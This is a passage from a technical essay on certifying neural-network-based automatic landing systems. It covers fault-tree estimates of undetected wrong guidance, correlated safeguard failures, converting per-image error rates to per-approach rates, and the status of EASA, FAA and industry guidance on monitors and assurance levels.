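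Existing automatic landing systems handle this with an alert height. If a required redundant part fails above that height, the aircraft goes around; if one fails below it, the remaining parts complete the landing. A vision-based system could work the same way, requiring both channels and the navigation check to be working at the alert height. A higher alert height leaves more room for a go-around, but it also puts the aircraft farther from the runway, where the navigation check is less sensitive. The 100-metre database error becomes detectable only about 1 kilometre before the threshold, when the aircraft is just under 70 metres above the runway.

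Below the alert height, inertial navigation can replace the camera for a short time. With a velocity error of 0.1 metres per second and an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the position drifts by about 1.1 metres in the last 8 seconds. A radio altimeter can measure the height separately. This fallback works only if the last accepted position was right, because inertial navigation carries any error in that position through to touchdown.

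## Estimating the failure rate of the combined system

Each layer of the landing system misses some failures, so engineers need to estimate how often wrong guidance gets past all the layers. They can calculate this from the layers' error rates, but the answer depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently.

### A fault tree for wrong guidance

The standard tool for this calculation is the fault tree, which Stamatelatos and Vesely (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, describe for NASA. A fault tree starts with the event that engineers want to avoid, called the top event, and branches down into the failures that could cause it. Gates connect the branches. At an AND gate, the event above occurs only if all the events below it occur, while at an OR gate one of them is enough. For two independent events, the probabilities are

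AND: P = p₁ × p₂

OR: P = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, or about p₁ + p₂ if both are small

A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the top event. Engineers multiply the probabilities of the failures in each cut set, then add the products.

Here the top event is that the autopilot follows a dangerously wrong position during an approach and no check rejects it. To keep the tree small, the system has one self-checking pair of computers, one network, one monitor and one cross-check against an independent source. The tree has two minimal cut sets:

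- A computer makes an error, the pair fails to notice it, and the cross-check misses it.
- The model makes an error, the monitor accepts it, and the cross-check misses it.

All the inputs are illustrative.

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Approaches per flight hour | 1 |
| A computer produces a wrong result | 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| The pair lets such a result through | 1% |
| The model is dangerously wrong | 10⁻³ of approaches |
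| The monitor misses a model error | 52% |
| The cross-check misses an error that reaches it | 10⁻³ |

The 52% is the share of errors that three monitors together missed in the runway test by Dario and colleagues. The other values are round numbers that nobody measured. The tree also gives the monitor no credit for catching hardware faults, although it would catch some. The result is

P = (10⁻⁵ × 0.01 + 10⁻³ × 0.52) × 10⁻³ ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

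Hardware faults contribute only 10⁻¹⁰ of this, and model errors contribute the rest. The total is low enough for a major failure condition, but about five times the usual target for a hazardous one and 500 times the target for a catastrophic one.

With one approach per flight hour, the failure rate per approach equals the rate per hour. The FAA uses the same conversion for failures that matter only in certain phases of flight. It applies the hourly target to each flight as if the flight lasted one hour, whatever its actual length. The limit for a catastrophic landing failure is therefore one in a billion landings, whereas averaging over a two-hour flight would allow two in a billion. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) also states its example requirements per approach, with 10⁻⁹ for a wrong pitch angle and 10⁻⁷ for a wrong latitude.

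### What each safeguard contributes

Removing one safeguard at a time shows how much the total depends on it.

| Design | From hardware faults | From model errors | Total per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One computer instead of a pair | 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| No monitor | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| No cross-check | 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

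The cross-check reduces the total a thousandfold, the monitor roughly halves it, and the second computer reduces it by about 2%. A better pair would barely change the result, whereas halving the model's error rate would halve the total. Without the cross-check, the hardware and model terms are equal only if

model error rate × 0.52 = 10⁻⁷

which means that the model errs on about 2 in 10 million approaches. The assumed rate of 10⁻³ is about 5,000 times higher. As long as the model is anywhere near that rate, developers who want fewer undetected errors should work on the model and the cross-check before they improve the computers.

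Layers also make the evidence easier to collect. To bring the total down to 10⁻⁹ with the other values unchanged, the model could err on at most about 1.7 in a million approaches. By the earlier formula for failure-free testing, supporting that rate takes about 1.7 million approaches without an error, far fewer than the three billion needed to support 10⁻⁹ directly. To support its miss rate of 10⁻³, the cross-check must catch about 3,000 dangerous errors without missing any. Developers can produce these errors by feeding false positions into the system, although artificial errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

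The second computer is still necessary. With a single computer, hardware faults alone would cause undetected wrong guidance at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure, and no improvement to the model could compensate for it.

Hardware redundancy also protects availability, which this tree doesn't measure because a computer that stops working produces no wrong guidance. If each computer fails independently at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and a second pair is on standby, the probability of losing both pairs in the same hour is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. False rejections will probably interrupt the function far more often than hardware failures will. But inertial navigation can cover a rejection that lasts a few frames, whereas a failed computer may not recover before landing.

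### Layers that fail together

The calculation assumes that the cross-check works equally well whether the model is right or wrong. Suppose the cross-check relies partly on the crew, who compare the guidance with the view outside. Poor visibility makes the model more likely to err and the crew less likely to notice. If poor visibility raises the cross-check's miss rate to 10⁻² on the approaches where the model is wrong, the total becomes 5.2 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the first estimate.

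Average error rates can hide this dependence. Suppose 5% of approaches take place in poor visibility, and these account for 90% of the model's errors and half of the cross-check's misses. Averaged over all approaches, both rates are still 10⁻³. In poor visibility, however, the model errs on 1.8% of approaches and the cross-check misses 1% of errors. These approaches alone contribute

0.05 × 0.018 × 0.52 × 0.01 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁶

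while all the others together add only about 3 × 10⁻⁸. A developer who measured each layer separately and multiplied the averages would underestimate the risk by a factor of nine.

Certification rules may not allow the factor of 0.05 either. The FAA says that applicants should usually assume a probability of 1 for weather in which an aircraft is designed to operate, including the low visibility of automatic landings. The same system then has a failure probability of 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, which is too high even for a major failure condition.

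If the cross-check uses satellite navigation, it is unavailable on approaches where an airline uses the camera because of jamming. The rate for those approaches is then 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ unless another source takes over. Dependence matters most for the safeguard with the lowest miss rate, because a shared cause can raise that rate by the largest factor. The monitor already misses about half of the errors, so even if it missed all of them in bad conditions, the total would only double.

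A safeguard may also have stopped working without anyone noticing. In an FAA example, a part that fails at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour can stay broken for 1,000 hours before maintenance finds it, so the probability that it is broken reaches 4 × 10⁻³. If this failure disabled the cross-check, the miss rate would rise from 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻³ and the total to 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. Testing the part before every 2.5-hour flight would cut the probability of a hidden failure to 10⁻⁵, too low to affect the total much.

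Such dependence can dominate the result, so the FAA expects engineers to look for it with separate studies. A zonal safety analysis covers equipment in the same part of the aircraft, and a particular risk analysis covers outside events such as fire, lightning or a bird strike. A common mode analysis covers shared errors in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance. For vision-based landing, the common mode analysis would also have to cover shared training images and the runway database.

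### From images to flight hours

The tree requires the share of approaches on which the model is dangerously wrong, but developers usually measure the share of images it gets wrong. Suppose a model is wrong on 0.1% of images and processes 30 per second. Over a three-minute approach, it processes 5,400 images and produces an average of 5.4 wrong outputs. This average does not give the share of approaches that are dangerous, because that also depends on how the wrong outputs are distributed.

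| Distribution of the wrong outputs | Approaches with at least one | Approaches with a full second of them |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from image to image | 99.5% | Practically none |
| Every image wrong on a few approaches, none on the others | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If errors occur independently in each frame, nearly every approach has a few isolated errors, which a Kalman filter can discount. If errors instead last for a whole approach, the aircraft receives a wrong position throughout one approach in a thousand. Real errors are probably closer to the second case, because successive frames show the same runway in the same light.

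The chance that the monitor misses an error lasting 30 frames also depends on whether its decisions are independent from frame to frame. If they are, the chance of it accepting 30 wrong outputs in a row is 0.52³⁰, or about 3 in a billion. If it accepts or rejects all the frames of an error together, the chance is 52%. The tree uses 52% because the published test gives no evidence that the decisions are independent.

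Statistical guarantees for a network assume independently sampled data, both in development and in operation, as Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so 54,000 frames from ten recorded approaches are much closer to ten trials than to 54,000 as evidence. Developers therefore have to replay whole approaches and count those with a dangerous error. To support a rate of 10⁻³ per approach, they need about 3,000 approaches without such an error, spread over different runways and conditions.

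Typical image classifiers are far less accurate than safety requires, even before any conversion from errors per image to failures per hour. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) distinguishes parts that engineers rate by failures per use from parts they rate by failures per hour. It notes that the best classifiers on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, are wrong about once in 100 images, even when only one of their first five guesses has to be right. It adds that a classifier that failed once in 100 million images would still be unusable in a car that tolerates one failure in a billion images. Both rates are per image, so they are directly comparable. Comparing a classifier's error rate with a limit per driving hour would first require knowing how its errors cluster.

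### Requirements for an emergency braking system

Engineers can also start with a safety target at the top of a fault tree and work down to derive how well the model must perform. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an emergency braking system on taxiing aircraft. A neural network detects "No Entry" signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and the system warns the crew if the aircraft approaches one. The system can also brake, but the study covers only the warning.

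The pilots are still responsible for seeing the sign, so a missing or false warning is a minor failure condition with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai used an earlier study's division of this target among the system's parts. In that study, the learned component could miss a sign with a probability of at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, assuming two signs per flight.

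The system uses 12 successive images to make a decision. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the network must detect a sign from 85 metres away. A pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, which is enough for 12 images at about ten per second.

The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If each image fails independently with probability p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution:

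P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai set the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would be good enough, because the vote over 12 images brings the failure rate below the target.

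Pai then calculated how many test images a developer needs. Hoeffding's inequality, the bound described earlier for error rates on unseen images, gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the tolerated gap between the measured and the true error rate, and δ is the accepted probability of a larger gap. Pai chose half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124 for ε, or 0.012, and 0.001 for δ. The answer is 26,393 independent samples.

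Several assumptions make the task easier than it would be on a real airport:

- The camera works, and the images arrive uncorrupted and in the right order.
- Nothing in view resembles a "No Entry" sign.
- A sign is always present, so the network cannot raise a false alarm.

Pai says that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

Independence between images matters most. If the 12 images share their errors completely, the network finds a sign in all of them or in none. A network that meets the requirement of 0.1 could then miss 10% of signs, 500 times the target. Much weaker sharing can still push the failure rate above the target. Suppose the network misses one sign in 1,000 in all 12 images, perhaps because the sign is faded. Such signs add only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate per image, which would be hard to detect in a test, but they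 alone make the failure rate five times the target.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. The paper uses the binomial formula to set requirements but warns against using it to verify that a network meets them. It also argues that a network verified against all the requirements will meet the safety target. That is true if verification includes the requirement on missed signs, but meeting the requirement on single images is not enough, as the faded sign example shows. Testing for missed signs directly would take about 15,000 independent encounters without a miss. That is feasible for a minor failure condition, but each step up in severity would multiply the number by about 100.

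### Whether a model error can have a probability

Many safety engineers object to assigning probabilities to model errors. A trained network that no longer learns is as deterministic as conventional software, whose assurance guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. The FAA says that errors may cause failures but are not themselves failures, and it applies its numerical targets only to "statistically controllable" contributors. Recommended practice also restricts the basic events of a fault tree to hardware failures. These engineers argue that assigning the model an error probability of 10⁻³ treats a design flaw as if it were random wear, and may lead a developer to accept the flaw instead of fixing it.

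Pai's reply is that the chance lies in the inputs. Let X be the set of possible images and Pr(x) the probability that image x occurs in service. If e(x) is 1 for images on which the network is wrong and 0 for all others, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ e(x) × Pr(x), summed over all x in X

Suppose a network always misplaces one runway when the sun is low, and one in 1,000 of the fleet's approaches is to that runway in that light. The network fails on all of those approaches and no others, but the fleet still experiences the error at a rate of 10⁻³ per approach. Fault trees can include such events, since NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* explicitly allows software errors.

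The reply shows that the probability has a meaning, but estimating it requires Pr(x), which nobody knows exactly. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* has developers list the operating conditions and their expected proportions. Those proportions can change when an airline opens a new route or an airport repaints its markings, which changes the failure rate even though the network stays the same. They also differ between operators. An airline based at the problem runway might encounter the low sun every week, and a fleet average of 10⁻³ would then understate the risk to its passengers.

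The objection is therefore strongest when someone presents a single number as a fixed property of the network, as a component's failure rate can be. It is weaker when developers use the number as a budget, state the conditions it assumes, and check the most difficult ones separately. In either case, they need to correct a known error on a particular runway, however little it adds to the average.

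## What certification authorities ask of the two safeguards

Before a landing system can guide an aircraft with passengers, a certification authority has to accept the evidence that the system is safe. Authorities have long-established rules for redundant hardware. For learned components, the European regulator EASA has published guidance that calls for runtime monitoring, but the rules are still drafts. Under the guidance, a developer gets some credit for a monitor but cannot use it to justify less assurance for the model inside a component.

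### How existing rules credit redundancy

Section 25.1309 of the US regulations for large aircraft and the European specification CS-25 both require that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. If a wrong position could be catastrophic, a developer can't rely on one computer, even one that fails only once in ten billion hours. Two computers satisfy the rule only if no shared cause can corrupt both, so the developer also has to analyse common causes such as the power supply and the camera.

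Four industry documents describe how developers usually show compliance.

| Document | Subject | Its part in vision-based landing |
|---|---|---|
| ARP4754B | Development of aircraft and systems | Assigning an assurance level to the function and to each part |
| ARP4761A | Methods of safety assessment | Fault trees and the analysis of common causes |
| DO-254 | Development of electronic hardware | Custom circuits, such as an FPGA that compares the channels |
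| DO-178C | Development of software | The selection logic and the program that runs the network |

ARP4754B allows lower assurance levels when a failure condition can occur only if two independent parts both go wrong. The developer can keep one part at the full level and lower the other, or lower both by one level.

| Worst failure condition | One part alone | One part at the full level | Both parts lowered |
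|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A, and the other no lower than C | B and B |
| Hazardous | B | B, and the other no lower than D | C and C |

Independence here concerns development errors. The two functions should have different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement can't affect both, and developers should build the parts differently, so that they don't repeat the same mistake. Copies of one network meet neither condition. A third identical computer makes a hardware failure less likely, but it doesn't change the software's assurance level.

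Two different networks that detect runway corners in a camera image share most of their requirements and may share training data. A network and a satellite receiver have much less in common, so a developer can more easily argue that they are independent.

### Monitoring requirements in EASA's Concept Paper

The most detailed guidance on learned components is the second issue of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024. It sets out objectives that EASA expects future rules to contain and suggests ways to meet them. The paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. One of its use cases is a visual landing guidance system from the Swiss company Daedalean.

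The paper covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that act automatically but that a person can override (Level 2). For example, an automatic landing that the pilot can abort is Level 2. EASA expects such systems to be at least as safe as equivalent conventional ones.

Many of the objectives apply to what EASA calls an AI/ML constituent, which can contain a learned model and the conventional software and hardware that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. Under Objective DA-02, the developer has to write requirements for this constituent before training begins. These include requirements to monitor the operational design domain (ODD), monitor performance, detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and record data.

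EASA also expects a plan for inputs outside the stated conditions. It distinguishes the conditions in which the whole system should work from the ODD of the constituent, which may be narrower. Suppose a landing system has to work in mist, but its network is designed only for clear air. In mist, another function, such as satellite navigation guidance, has to take over. In thick fog, which is outside the whole system's limits, EASA expects an alert and a procedure that keeps the aircraft safe, such as a go-around.

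Checking these limits is fairly simple for a few numbers, such as distance and descent angle. EASA acknowledges that it is much harder for images and mentions OOD detectors as one possible technique. The paper sets no minimum detection rate, so the developer must derive one from the safety assessment. The three monitors that Dario and colleagues tested on runway images missed 52% of the detector's errors, so current monitors may fall far short of such a requirement.

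The system should diagnose any failure, tell the crew what went wrong and, where possible, propose a solution. Comparing two copies of a network helps with diagnosis because a difference between them points to a hardware fault. Close to the ground, however, the crew has no time to read an explanation, so the alert has to give an immediate instruction.

### How EASA treats uncertainty

EASA asks developers to list every source of uncertainty and classify it as aleatory (noise in the data) or epistemic (a lack of knowledge). They should reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as practical and assess how the rest affects the whole system.

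EASA addresses epistemic uncertainty through learning assurance, its process for showing that the data are complete and representative and that the model works on new inputs.

This analysis takes place during development. EASA does not require the network to estimate its uncertainty for each image, but says that such estimates may feed a monitor and contribute to the safety case. In principle, a network without variance outputs could meet these objectives if other monitors covered the ODD and unfamiliar images.

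Learning assurance can reduce gaps in the training data, but some will probably remain when the system enters service. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch inputs that fall into those gaps. A network's own standard deviation is a poor substitute for this detection, as the Airbus team's approach in fog showed.

### From test results to a safety assessment

Conventional safety assessments assign failure probabilities to hardware but not to software. For learned components, however, EASA says that where a safety assessment needs numbers, test results should give a cautious estimate of how often each kind of model failure will occur. EASA acknowledges that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

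It suggests a procedure that, for vision-based landing, could look like this:

1. List the ways in which the component can fail, such as missing the runway or placing its far end more than a set distance from the true position.
2. Choose a measure of performance and a limit for each failure.
3. Convert the measured performance into a failure probability.
4. Add a margin for the possible gap between test results and performance on new inputs.
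5. Calculate how later processing, such as filtering, changes the probability.
6. Look for conditions with unusually large errors, and exclude them or protect against them through the architecture.
7. Derive the safety requirements from the results.

The margin in step 4 can be larger than the failure rate. For example, the margin calculated earlier for 55,000 test images, about 0.6 percentage points, is six times an error rate of one in 1,000. If a margin is too large, EASA suggests finding a tighter bound or changing the system, including its architecture. It also warns that these error rates are averages, so a developer still has to examine difficult conditions separately.

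If a developer duplicates a function to make it more reliable, EASA also wants evidence that reliability has improved, such as a check that the two versions' errors are uncorrelated. Even a small correlation matters when errors are rare, and it is harder to detect than a strong one. Suppose two models are each wrong on one landing approach in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one approach in a million. A correlation of only 0.01 raises this to about 11 in a million, and a developer would need about 270,000 independent approaches to expect three shared errors.

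The assessment continues after certification. Developers should record operational data and set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. Suppose they assume in the safety assessment that the comparison with satellite navigation rejects one approach in 1,000, and a fleet makes 800 approaches a day. The fleet should have about 24 rejections in 30 days. If it has 60, the conditions have changed or the assumption was wrong. Missed errors cause no alert, so someone has to look for them afterwards, for instance by comparing recorded visual positions with the touchdown point.

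### Monitors as safety risk mitigation

EASA recognises that developers may not be able to meet every objective for learning assurance and explainability (the ability to give people understandable information about how a model reached its output). If this leaves a residual risk, the developer has to add what EASA calls safety risk mitigation. EASA's main example, which is close to the Simplex pattern, is a monitor that checks the model's output in real time and, when necessary, disables the function and hands over to a conventional backup.

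Such a monitor can compensate only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, not for an incomplete safety assessment or security analysis. The safety assessment should also cover the monitor, which may have to meet requirements for independence from the model. EASA expects developers to need this protection more often for more critical functions and more autonomous systems.

The backup may be difficult to provide. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) that aviation is adopting machine learning for problems that conventional engineering can't readily solve, such as perception in poor visibility. For these problems, a conventional backup has to work differently, for example by using satellite signals instead of camera images.

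### Systems without a human in real time

A pilot who can override an automatic landing is one more check on the network. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to systems without that check. The human user of such a Level 3 system may be at a remote location or absent during the operation (EASA, 2026). The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. Comments were due by 12 August.

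mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes two ways to replace continuous human supervision. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system takes over the supervisor's role. The draft also links safety risk mitigation more closely to advanced automation with little or no direct human oversight, according to the essay.

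In vision-based landing, remote oversight could help high above the ground, where a remote pilot has time to order a go-around. It offers little protection in the last eight seconds, because the pilot must first notice the alert and understand the situation. Delegated oversight could respond in time, but like any monitor, the overseeing system would need information that the network did not produce.

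The essay also reports that EASA could lower the required assurance level by one if a developer shows that a system has a "net safety benefit", meaning that it makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions, could not take the level below a set minimum and would need approval from an EASA board. Adding a monitor would not be enough to qualify, because the reduction would depend on the benefit of the whole system.

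### Which documents are binding

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA (2026) describes the proposal as its response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and models trained by supervised or unsupervised learning. It therefore doesn't yet cover aircraft that land without human supervision.

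AVweb reported on 10 September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) says that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

Industry is preparing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, through a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International. According to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), a draft was open for comment from August to mid-September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but the EUROCAE working group's page gives 31 December 2026 as the target. The later date looks more realistic because EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), issued in June, still lists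 ED-324 as under development.

The FAA has published a roadmap for AI safety assurance but is still working on detailed guidance. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025) quotes the FAA as explaining that the basic difficulty is that "the implementation is learned, rather than designed". The FAA also distinguishes models that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reported that the FAA and EASA were still developing ways to adapt existing standards. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, also notes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

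| Document | Legal force | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| US section 25.1309 | Binding regulation | In force |
| European CS-25 | Binding for a project once it is part of the certification basis | In force |
| EU AI Act | Binding law, which EASA has to reflect in aviation rules | In force since August 2024, with obligations phased in |
| ARP4754B, ARP4761A, DO-254, DO-178C | Industry documents, usually used to show compliance | Published |
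| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Guidance | Published in March 2024 |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance | Comments closed in August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft specifications | Awaiting EASA's response to comments in September 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Under development in June 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | Plan for future work | Published in 2024 |

### The first traffic detection system

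Certification projects are already testing these ideas. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected that the first applications might be a runway-overrun warning and then a traffic detection system, both within 12 months. The most advanced known traffic detection project is Daedalean's camera system, which looks for aircraft, birds and balloons and warns the pilot. It has a version for aeroplanes, called PilotEye, and one for helicopters.

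In June 2025, AIN reported that Daedalean was seeking level C approval for PilotEye from both EASA and the FAA, and expected it by the end of that year. The system had passed two of four audits. In autumn 2025, *Daedalean PilotEye*, published by the US pilots' association AOPA, also reported that two audits were complete, with the third due to begin that summer. It also reported that the drone manufacturer Destinus planned to buy Daedalean. It is unclear whether PilotEye has since passed the remaining audits, and no approval has become public.

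The known safeguards depend mainly on how pilots use the system. It supplements existing traffic warnings, and the pilot decides what to do. The network does not learn in flight, and the company tests each update before technicians install it on the ground. AOPA notes that the system performs less well as visibility worsens and that Daedalean is working on adding infrared cameras. Neither article mentions redundant computers or a runtime monitor, although the product may have them.

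If PilotEye misses a glider, the pilot can still look out of the window and use the other traffic equipment. An automatic landing system, by contrast, has to keep giving correct guidance until touchdown. Approval of PilotEye would therefore be useful evidence that a learned component can reach level C, but it would not settle what an automatic landing system needs.

### Whether a monitor can lower the assurance of the model

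Conventional software provides a precedent. Under DO-178C, a developer can build a monitored function to the assurance level that its loss requires, instead of the higher level that an undetected wrong output would require. Three conditions apply:

- The monitor has the assurance level required by the most severe failure of the function.
- It detects the faults it is meant to catch in all the necessary conditions.
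- A fault that makes the function dangerous cannot also disable the monitor.

For vision-based landing, the comparison with satellite navigation comes closest to meeting these conditions. It is a conventional program, so developers can build it to level A, and it uses independent information, but it stops working when someone jams the satellite signals. The check against the known runway dimensions is also a conventional program, but it can't catch the error if the network locates a parallel runway of the same size. A limit on the network's uncertainty estimate fails the third condition, because the fault that shifts a corner's estimated position may also make its standard deviation too small.

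Even with a perfect monitor, the function can still be lost. If that loss would be hazardous or worse, as it may be just above a foggy runway, the model still needs a high assurance level. How much the monitor can lower that level therefore depends on the fallback.

EASA is more restrictive about learned components. At first, it will accept only constituents that contain no items at level A or B, and it allows no reduction in assurance level for items inside a constituent. It cites lack of experience as one reason and says it will revisit the limits later. A system may contain several constituents with different levels. The table applies these provisions to a monitor. The last row is an interpretation, because EASA does not address that case directly.

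| Possible benefit of a monitor | Position under Issue 2 |
|---|---|
| A lower calculated rate of undetected errors | Possible with sufficient evidence |
| Acceptance of some unmet objectives for learning assurance or explainability | Possible through safety risk mitigation |
| A lower assurance level for the model inside its constituent | Not allowed |
| A lower assurance level for the whole constituent because of an independent function outside it | Not excluded, but the developer has to show independence |

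The last row could matter for automatic landing. Under ARP4754B, a conventional function at level A could in principle protect a learned constituent at level C. The conventional function would have to be outside the constituent, because EASA does not accept level A items inside one. Two learned channels at level B would not be acceptable, even if their errors were independent.

Industry has experience with a more permissive approach in other applications. Practice F3269, from the standards body ASTM International, describes a monitor for aircraft systems with complex functions. The monitor switches to a recovery function before the complex function can cause harm. Daedalean was more cautious with PilotEye, choosing a pilot aid at level C.

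Researchers disagree about how much a monitor can contribute. In Bansal and colleagues' Simplex work, the verified function guarantees safety within its limits, so errors in the neural network mainly reduce availability. That argument requires a safe action to fall back on, such as braking. Dario and colleagues are more cautious because their monitors left the runway detector with too little availability for a safety-critical system.

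These positions suggest that a developer can get credit for a conventional cross-check more easily than for a monitor that examines only the image or the network. To get that credit on approaches without satellite navigation, the developer needs another independent source of position data. Inertial navigation could serve for a short time, if tests show how long its error stays small enough to detect a dangerous error in the vision-based position.
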